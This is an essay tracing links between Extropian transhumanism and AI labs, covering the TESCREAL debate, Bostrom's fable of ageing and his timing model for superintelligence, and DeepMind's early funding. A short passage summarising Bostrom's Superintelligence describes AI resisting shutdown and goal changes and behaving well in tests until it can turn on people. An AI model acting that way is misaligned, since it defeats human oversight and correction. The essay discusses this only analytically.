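# Transhumanist roots of the AI labs: the Extropians, Nick Bostrom and the case against death

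## The Extropians, the World Transhumanist Association and the claim that AI labs descend from them

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and perhaps death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, but an organised movement only appeared in the late 1980s, in California, around a small magazine called *Extropy*. Its readers, most of them libertarians, called themselves Extropians. They discussed building machines far more intelligent than people, transferring human minds to computers and ending ageing at a time when few academics would discuss these ideas.

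DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some critics say these companies grew out of the Extropian movement and still pursue its aims. Others think the link is weak, or that it proves little. Judging these views requires some history, because the people involved passed through several organisations that disagreed with one another.

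### A magazine and a mailing list

Max More, a British philosopher then studying in Los Angeles, and a fellow student, Tom Bell, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy and used it loosely for a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. Some accounts say the Extropy Institute, the non-profit that ran the movement's conferences, was founded the same year. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who took part in the movement, gives 1992 as the institute's founding date in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), so 1988 is probably only the year the magazine began.

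More wrote a creed for the group, the Extropian Principles, and revised it several times. The 1993 version had five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last heading covered the group's politics. Spontaneous order is the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for the order that emerges, without anyone planning it, when many people deal freely with each other. Extropians applied the idea to money and law as well as to ordinary markets. In the 1998 version, More replaced spontaneous order with "open society", which left more room for people who were not libertarians.

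The institute's email list probably did more than the magazine to spread these ideas. A searchable archive, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds about 130,000 messages that some 2,000 people wrote over roughly eight years, or about 256,000 with the successor list included. Bostrom posted there, as did the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the cryptographer Hal Finney, who later received the first Bitcoin payment. But being on the list doesn't necessarily mean that someone's later projects were transhumanist. Julian Assange was on it too, and WikiLeaks is not generally seen as a transhumanist project.

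Yudkowsky made the boldest argument about superhuman AI at seventeen, in the 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AIs as capable as human researchers do that research, and run on the computers they are improving, the first doubling still takes two years, but the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so in theory speed becomes infinite within four years. The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and not every Extropian accepted that. Hanson, who organised a discussion of such predictions for the magazine's online edition in 1998, was one of the sceptics.

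Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*, which *Extropy* printed in 1994, treats mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer, as a problem in labour economics. Anyone who could run one upload could copy it, so the supply of workers would grow until wages fell to the cost of running one more copy. Members also signed up for cryonics (preserving a body or brain at low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival). More went on to run Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, which preserved Finney in 2014. The group also liked to predict when advances would happen. In 1995 seven Extropians, including the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids.

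### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. According to Bostrom's history, they wanted an organization for transhumanists of all political views and a form of transhumanism that academics could respect, free of the cultishness that critics saw in earlier groups.

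The association's founding declaration claimed a moral right to use technology to extend one's mental and physical capacities, a right Extropians also supported. Much of the rest differed from Extropianism in emphasis. The declaration warned that advanced technology might drive intelligent life extinct, called for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions, and expressed concern for the well-being of all sentient creatures, including animals and artificial minds. It backed no party or political platform.

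The World Transhumanist Association's members leaned further left than the Extropians had. James Hughes, a sociologist and democratic socialist who helped run the association in the 2000s, wanted governments to make enhancement available to everyone. The writer R.U. Sirius (2023) recalls in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that before starting a magazine for the association around 2007, he admitted to its people that he was a leftist with a libertarian streak. One of them said he was too, and another was unsure about the libertarian streak.

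The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and the World Transhumanist Association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. DeepMind started in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Any influence the Extropians had on the labs therefore came through individuals and successor groups, the most important of which formed around Yudkowsky.

### From the list to LessWrong

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original goal was to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to believe that such a system would destroy humanity unless its builders first solved the problem of giving it the right goals. The institute turned to that problem, which he called Friendly AI.

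Its name came from the Singularity, a predicted period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extrapolates exponential trends in computing to predict a Singularity in 2045.

Yudkowsky began blogging about reasoning and its failures in 2006, alongside Hanson, and in 2009 moved the essays to a new site, LessWrong. The community that grew up around them, the rationalists, overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the case for a line of descent rests on Yudkowsky's dealings with people who went on to found AI labs.

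### Gebru and Torres's argument

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, makes that case most fully. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR after leaving Google, wrote it with Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years inside the movement that Torres now attacks. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect and want the Singularity. Modern cosmism is close to Extropianism but puts more emphasis on settling space. Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future matter more than almost anything else we do.

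Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle drives the race to build AGI. According to a summary by Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They find that the seven ideologies share members, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who each belong to several, and a story about the end of history in which AGI brings either utopia or doom. They say the ideologies also share patrons, a group of current and former billionaires that includes Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Marc Andreessen and Sam Bankman-Fried and has put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

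The figure for money counts both Tallinn, who has paid for research into the dangers of AI, and Andreessen, who campaigns against people who want to slow AI down, so it cannot show who paid for any particular lab. The overlap of members is better evidence because readers can check each name.

The paper's most contested claim is about eugenics. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres distinguish early eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a second wave starting in the 1990s, whose supporters hope to improve people within one generation through genetic engineering. They place the bundle in the second wave. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, they say that the old movement's racism, ableism and sexism remain widespread among people building AGI. Their evidence includes a preoccupation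 with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for claims about race and intelligence. Critics also cite a message that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student, which asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised for the message in January 2023, while Torres was preparing an article on it for Truthdig.

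Gebru and Torres also argue in the paper that AGI is an unsafe goal. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, they say, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Whether they are right about this does not depend on any of this history.

Torres (2026) has since gone further, arguing in *The Media Is Failing Us*, published that November, that the founders of the AI companies set out to realise a techno-utopian vision rather than make a profit, that every major company in the race emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement, and that profit became a significant motive only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Torres had previously given profit a larger role. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in June 2023, they wrote that the profit motive of course drove Microsoft and Google, and that ideology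 was the other, equally integral part of the picture. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), they still told an interviewer that utopian ideologies were half of the explanation and capitalism the other half.

These statements can all be true, because the newer claim is about founders, who often want different things from the corporations that finance them. But "every" seems too strong, since Meta's AI laboratory started in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a neural network researcher with no known Extropian past and little patience for talk of AI doom. The claim is more plausible for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though it needs separate evidence for each.

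### Objections and replies

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees with Gebru and Torres that the people they group together share some assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that our descendants, biological or otherwise, should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything that matters. Brennan thinks a word for these shared assumptions helps outsiders, just as "liberal democracy" would help the peasant.

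Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who joins it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman (a being with abilities or a lifespan far beyond those of any present human). Many people in the field have never heard of most of the seven ideologies. Brennan also argues that the worry does not require an unusual philosophy. Someone who believes that AI might kill everybody within thirty years has reason enough to care about it, whatever they think of people in the far future. Similarly, a lab founder who expects AGI soon has ordinary motives for building it, such as money, fame and scientific curiosity.

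Torres denies ever having claimed that everyone under one of the letters is a "TESCREAList", and says that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare are not. Jaiswal quotes a similar caveat from the 2024 paper, that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone pursuing AGI subscribes to them. These caveats answer the charge of lumping everyone together, but they also weaken inferences from association. If many people in these circles do not hold the beliefs, a founder's presence at a conference is only a reason to look for further evidence.

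Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh object from the left. In a 2023 essay they accuse Gebru and Torres of conspiracy thinking, and say that the label forces incompatible philosophies together and ignores the progressive wing of each. They were still making this case in November 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where they argued for a futurism that does not belong to the rich. The history of the World Transhumanist Association confirms that transhumanism had a progressive wing. Torres, in conversation with Sirius, readily agreed that transhumanists vary, but called Hughes's influence minor next to Bostrom's and said that the term is meant to capture the strands that became powerful. That selection seems fair if the aim is to explain the labs, but it is a poor way to describe transhumanists in general, who are the target of the charge of inherited eugenics.

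The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, calls the eugenics argument a genetic fallacy, because having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make anyone a eugenicist. This correctly answers the point about Huxley but not the evidence about present attitudes, which has to be judged by what people now say and do. Torres's position is less absolute than the paper's title suggests. They told Sirius that altering embryos to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, but that they worry about what happens once the practice slides into enhancement.

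The idea of superintelligence is also older than the Extropians. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion" in which an ultraintelligent machine designs a still better one, and so on. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That sentence, written more than twenty years before *Extropy*, contains nearly all of the modern debate. So an AI researcher could have adopted superintelligence as a goal without any contact with More's mailing list. But Turing and Good did not provide a community with conferences, donors and young people who planned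 careers around the idea.

That community also never settled on a view of AI. In January 2026 four veterans of the list, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the designer Natasha Vita-More, debated the subject online. The account in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a declared transhumanist, but the positions are clear enough. More stressed the danger of doing without AGI, because ageing is killing everyone alive and AGI could help. Yudkowsky held that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies, because nobody can inspect how today's systems work inside. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and would count a conventional war as a success if humanity survived.

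The others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the near-perfect safety Yudkowsky demanded, and thought language models might only be tools for building a more transparent successor. Someone raised the possibility of enhancing human brains instead, but Yudkowsky was sceptical of that too. Vita-More remarked that they had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned".

Torres argues that disagreements of this kind are about how to reach the future, not what it should look like. DAIR quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and the accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Torres has a point, since More and Yudkowsky would both like to live for a very long time. But founding an AI company means choosing a particular way to reach that future. Someone can share the Extropian hope and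 still conclude that nobody should build AGI, so the hope cannot by itself explain why others founded labs.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes TESCREAL as a name for both the dominant Silicon Valley worldview and the history that produced it. Because the term covers both, evidence that a chief executive holds the worldview can be mistaken for evidence of where the executive got it. A technologist might pick up the same hopes from science fiction, or from Good. Torres told Sirius that many people in the industry would not even use the word "transhumanism", and that Torres's own belief that it is pervasive there is a strong suspicion.

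### Three questions for each lab

The claim is better split into three questions about each company. The first is whether its founders took part in these circles. Working for the Singularity Institute or speaking at its events before founding the lab would be strong evidence, while reading Kurzweil as a teenager would be weak evidence. The second is whether people from the circles supplied money or introductions, which they could have done even for a founder who cared nothing for transhumanism and simply needed an investor. The third is whether the lab's leaders state the same aims. These have to be recognisably transhumanist, such as ending ageing, uploading minds or creating posthumans. Wanting to build AGI is not enough, since Turing and Good had already imagined such machines.

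Even those aims are of two kinds, personal longevity and a vast far future. Sirius, who edited Humanity+'s magazine until 2010, remembers people who talked about living longer and hardly ever about trillions of future digital minds. Torres agreed that the early transhumanists were thinking largely about their own fate, and said that the focus shifted towards the size of the far future during the 2000s. A lab leader who promises longer lives to people now alive is closer to the older aim. Both aims appear in the work of Bostrom, who has written about death for more than twenty years.

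## Bostrom's arguments about death, from the dragon fable to the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) is a fairy tale about ageing that does not mention AI. His best-known work on AI over the next two decades put safety before speed. He then used reasoning much like the fable's to argue that people alive today could rationally accept a high risk of extinction for the sake of superintelligence.

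The copy of the fable on Bostrom's website lists a first version in 2001 and publication in the Journal of Evolution and Technology in 2002. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the text cites articles from 2003 and 2004. Somebody probably copied the line from a different Bostrom paper, on existential risks, which appeared in that issue of the journal. The Journal of Medical Ethics accepted the fable in April 2004 and published it in April 2005.

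### The dragon and the missile

In Bostrom's fable, a giant dragon demands ten thousand people every evening. Curses, swords and poison all fail, so people obey. They always send the old, although in the story the old are as healthy as the young. The dragon grows and eventually demands a hundred thousand people a day. In a commentary after the story, Bostrom estimates that ageing kills roughly that many in reality, at 70 people a minute, or 100,800 a day.

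The king builds a railway to the mountain. He employs registrars to track whose turn it is, clerks to pay pensions to bereaved families, and comforters who ride with the victims and give them spirits and drugs. All this costs a seventh of the economy, the share that the United States then spent on health care. Bostrom complains that we spend nearly the whole health budget on care and on individual diseases, and hardly anything on ageing itself. The king also has a poor sense of proportion, losing a petition for an anti-dragon missile while his army hunts a tiger that killed one farmer.

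Some wise men defend the dragon by promising a life after death, and others say it keeps the population down. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality says that finitude is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. Bostrom took most of this speech almost word for word from real opponents of life extension, and a footnote cites Leon Kass, then chair of the US President's Council on Bioethics. A small boy interrupts the hearing to say that the dragon is bad and he wants his granny back, and the crowd takes his side.

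The missile takes twelve years to build, and one test shot hits a hospital and kills several hundred people. A week before the launch date, the chief scientist reports that the missile is ready. Firing that night would save 700,000 lives, but a miss would set the project back about four years, and the king tells her to check everything again. On the final evening a young clerk, the boy from the hearing, begs the king to stop the last train because his father is on it. The king refuses because any change in routine might make the dragon move. The missile strikes minutes after the train is due to arrive. The king then asks the clerk's forgiveness and wonders why they started so late. The passengers stand for everyone who will die of old age shortly before a cure but would have lived if the work had started earlier.

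The missile represents research on ageing. Bostrom's commentary mentions low-calorie diets and attempts to rejuvenate mice, but no thinking machines. He states the argument in three steps:

1. The people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon.
2. Our situation with ageing is closely analogous to theirs and has the same ethical structure.
3. Therefore we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing.

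Bostrom adds that the goal is more years of health, since extra years of sickness would be pointless. Hardly anyone will deny the first premise, so the argument depends on the second.

### Is ageing like a dragon?

The dragon attacks from outside, while ageing comes from our own bodies. This difference matters for assigning blame, but it seems a poor reason not to look for a cure, since we still try to cure cancer, which also starts in our own cells.

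A more important difference is that killing the dragon mostly lets people carry on with the lives they already had, whereas ending ageing would alter families, careers and politics. Bostrom concedes some of this and suggests that people may have to have children later and less often, or settle space. The fall in births would be more drastic than he makes it sound. If everyone faced only the risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years on average, and a stable population of eight billion would have room for fewer than six million births a year, compared with about 130 million now.

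Bostrom's commentary does not separately discuss entrenched power. Death now removes every dictator eventually, just as the fable's constitution forbids even the king to put off his turn for ever. A defender of the fable can answer that nobody would withhold heart surgery from the whole population to get rid of a few old tyrants. This seems right, but institutions would still need some other way to remove the tyrants.

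The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic argument from boredom in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He discusses a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has been 42 for about three hundred years, finds that nothing interests her any more and stops taking the elixir that keeps her alive. Williams thought anyone with a recognisable character would eventually run out of things worth doing. But the woman could stop taking the elixir, and people whom medicine had freed from ageing could stop their treatment too. His argument supports letting people refuse treatment, but not withholding it from those who still enjoy their lives.

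Kass worries that people who don't expect to die will put off whatever makes a life serious. Bostrom answers mainly with ridicule and a boy's grief, and this is the weakest part of the fable. The boy's grief shows that death is terrible for those left behind, but Kass's claim is about how people would live without death. A better answer is that life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800 without any obvious loss of seriousness, and that it is hard to say why eighty years should be the ideal length.

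*Letter from Utopia* (2008) goes further than the fable. Its imagined author is a posthuman who claims to be one of the reader's possible future selves and asks the reader to help bring that future about. The letter urges three changes: securing life, above all by defeating ageing; expanding human cognition, including the capacities for music, humour and understanding; and raising well-being far above its present range. The posthuman cannot really convey what such a life is like, so it asks the reader to remember their best moment and imagine something much better. People could accept everything in the fable and still want none of this, because the fable offers only more of the life they know.

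### Safety before speed

Bostrom had connected ageing with AI before the fable came out. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) lists technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly, including ways to eliminate ageing and disease, upload minds and revive cryonics patients. The Extropians had long hoped for these technologies. The paper recommends building superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, on the grounds that it could protect humanity from other dangers such as nanotechnological weapons.

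*Astronomical Waste*, from the same year, is about how much we lose by developing technology slowly. Bostrom estimates that we lose more than ten trillion potential lives for each second we delay settling our local supercluster of galaxies. He still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste less than one per cent of what is available, while extinction would waste all of it. For a utilitarian who counts possible future people equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

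That conclusion depends on giving weight to people who do not exist yet. The person-affecting view counts effects on people who exist now and gives no weight to creating new people. Someone who holds it has no reason to accept a delay of ten million years, or even of a hundred, because everyone now alive would be dead by then. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who hold this view should accept only a modified version of the argument, in which speed matters too.

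*Superintelligence* (2014), a book that several founders of AI labs read, explains why Bostrom thought the risk was high. Good's intelligence explosion might happen too fast for anyone to react, which could give the first superintelligence decisive power. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so becoming more intelligent would not in itself make the system kind. Almost any goal also gives an agent reasons to stay switched on, resist changes to its goals and acquire resources. A badly designed system could behave well until it was strong enough to turn on people, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety. Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

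A short passage in the same book says that the person-affecting view favours speed, because nearly everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a forerunner of the 2026 paper, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

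### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the person-affecting case at length. He compares building AGI to bypass surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, and prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some opponents make. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will die within months, and success would bring many years of better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die within decades.

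In the simplest model people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, and launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even with a 90% chance of extinction, the average person could expect another 140 years.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73. This is a little low, since people who have already reached 30 live past 73 on average, but a few more years hardly change the result. The 1,400 years assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. His range of 0.05% to 0.08% would give between 1,250 and 2,000 years, and a threshold between 96.8%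 and 98%. The result depends most on the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Call the yearly death rate m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400), and let the risk of catastrophe fall at a continuous rate r. Expected life-years are highest if the launch comes when the risk has dropped to

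(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

At that point another moment of waiting loses as much through ordinary deaths as it gains in safety. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest delays lie in between.

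Bostrom then adds complications, most of which shift the best date without changing the overall pattern. If people care less about distant years, centuries of extra life count for less, and the best date moves later. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, this impatience can move the date earlier, because people want the better life to start soon. He also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This makes somewhat longer waits optimal.

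Bostrom bases the case for a late pause on a model with two phases. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that they would then make very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and less and less after that as they ran out of tractable problems. On these assumptions, it is often best to pause for some months or a few years after reaching AGI, and in many cases to hurry beforehand to reach the productive phase sooner. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion depends mostly on the assumed burst of progress. If AGI turned out to be good at hiding its faults, as *Superintelligence* warned, researchers might learn much less from studying it.

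The king in the fable faced a similar choice. Waiting a week for extra checks meant 700,000 more deaths, while a miss would have meant four more years of tribute, or about 146 million deaths. The checks were therefore worthwhile if they cut the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point. But a failed superintelligence could kill everyone the project was supposed to save, whereas a miss would only have delayed the dragon's death.

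The best date also differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, which would favour a much later launch. He argues that old age now seems to have little to offer because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

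### Consent, extinction and the 97%

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, has long admired Bostrom and counts him among the main influences on his views about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than name a figure. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

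This objection holds even if the arithmetic is right. A heart patient agrees to their own operation, and a surgeon may not operate on someone who has refused, even if the odds are good. Bostrom considers people's concern for their children and parents, and thinks the two roughly cancel out, but that covers only relatives who are already alive.

Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom tell appalled readers that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom did say something like this in an online discussion of the paper. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He pointed out that *Astronomical Waste* had explored the opposite perspective in the same way. He had planned to cover that perspective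 in the new paper too, but left it out for length.

Philosophers often restrict an analysis in this way, and Bostrom announces the restriction in his subtitle and abstract. He also sets aside stranger considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He warns on practical grounds that a pause could come too early, drive research into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. But in the paper's conclusions he says without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, which is true only if the loss of all future generations counts for nothing.

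The sharpest objection in that discussion concerned a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter concluded that the simple model therefore treats a 97% risk of extinction the same as a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the extinction risk is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

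Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that the later models include some of what it omits. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers matched, and that the second deal would leave people with radically unequal outcomes. These points about the killing are fair, but they do not answer the point about descendants. The later models do not remove the problem either, because, as the commenter noted, they can still favour launching at high risk. In the 5% row of the table, launching after nine years gives the average person an expected 774 years of life and humanity a 32% chance of extinction. Waiting 40 years would cut that chance to about 6% and still leave an expected 507 years, so anyone who puts much value on humanity's survival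 would wait.

Bostrom denied that governments take such a long view, arguing that they are closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but his critics need only the weaker claim that most people would mind a great deal if humanity ended. According to Futurism's *Matrix Math*, he told Wired that he was a "fretful optimist" who had been irked by some of the arguments of doomers, who expect AI to kill everyone.

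Other commenters asked why people would have to die at the usual ages without superintelligence. Bostrom models a collapse in death rates before AGI is launched and finds that it can justify much longer waits for people who do not discount the future heavily, but he does not estimate how likely such a collapse is. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make a later launch better for people alive today. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods already work, but observed that hardly anyone signs up and that longevity research has been slow. The fable's original proposal, a large public research programme on ageing, would therefore also make it easier to wait for safer AI.

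## DeepMind and OpenAI: introductions, money and stated aims

Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped convince some founders of AI companies that superintelligence was possible, though neither founded one himself. One of DeepMind's founders moved in transhumanist circles, and the company's first large investment came from a backer of Yudkowsky's institute. OpenAI began five years after DeepMind, largely because Elon Musk and Sam Altman did not want Google, which had recently bought DeepMind, to build AGI first.

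### Legg, Hassabis and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had by far the closest links to the movement. Around the turn of the century he worked for Webmind, a start-up trying to train what MIT Technology Review in 2025 called a kind of digital baby brain. Webmind's founder, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had many transhumanist friends. After the company failed, Goertzel needed a title for a book about machines that could think as broadly as people. He says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew his working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

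In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel says he thought the phrase "artificial general intelligence" lacked pizazz, and later found that the researcher Mark Gubrud had already used it in passing. So Legg helped to popularise the term but did not coin it. Legg told MIT Technology Review that he had been thinking of a field of study rather than a particular machine, so the name is poor evidence of a transhumanist plan.

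Legg's later contacts are better evidence. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won him the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. *ExtroBritannia* (estropico, 2009), a notice sent to the successor of the Extropian mailing list, mentions the prize and advertises a talk that Legg was to give to British transhumanists on Halloween.

About fifty people came. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that Legg predicted researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward by the early 2020s. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to the largest supercomputers, but nobody would yet have a practical theory of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

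Legg had already argued with Yudkowsky about what to do in that case. In a 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described realising that he did not yet know how to build AI safely and had to stop. Legg objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose to someone less careful. He also doubted that anyone could solve it without a concrete design to study. He would rather make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, even if it would still probably kill everyone, than leave it to builders who had not considered safety at all. Yudkowsky replied that safety was part of designing an AGI, and that people who wanted to go ahead had not understood even the basic problems he had found.

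Hassabis reached AI by another route. He was a chess master at thirteen, worked on the hit video game *Theme Park* as a teenager, ran his own games studio and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. His doctoral research showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus struggle to imagine new scenes as well as to remember old ones. In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), he traced his interest in AI to reading science fiction, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and biographies of Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman as a teenager. This account fits his career, though founders tend to tidy up their life stories. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him at length for the history *The Infinity Machine* (2026), writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*).

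Yet Hassabis did speak at the crowd's main event, the Singularity Institute's annual Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had started the conference in 2006. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists talks by Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning and by Legg on measuring intelligence. Legg also joined a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Before the event, Hassabis stressed how his approach differed from the other talks on AGI. He said in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* that he wanted to find the brain's algorithms rather than copy the details of its neurons.

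Hassabis went to the institute's conference partly because he was looking for money and Thiel would be there. His talk is therefore weaker evidence that he belonged to these circles than a founder's talk there would normally be.

### Thiel's money and Tallinn's

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an early benefactor of the Singularity Institute. Hassabis told the New York Times, as Business Insider reported, that he spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

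Yudkowsky and the president of his institute, Nate Soares, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at one of its conferences. They list this among effects they regard with "ambivalence or regret", so they have little reason to exaggerate it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with making the connection and says he inspired one of DeepMind's founders.

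It is harder to say whether DeepMind would have failed without the introduction. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that Britain had few venture capitalists and that his plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, confused them. For a long time, as the company spent its first few million dollars, its software could not win a single point at the video game Pong, and he began to wonder whether they were ten or twenty years too early. An investor who already believed in AGI was probably easier to persuade and more patient than most. But Hassabis had planned to approach Thiel anyway, and he might have reached him without Yudkowsky.

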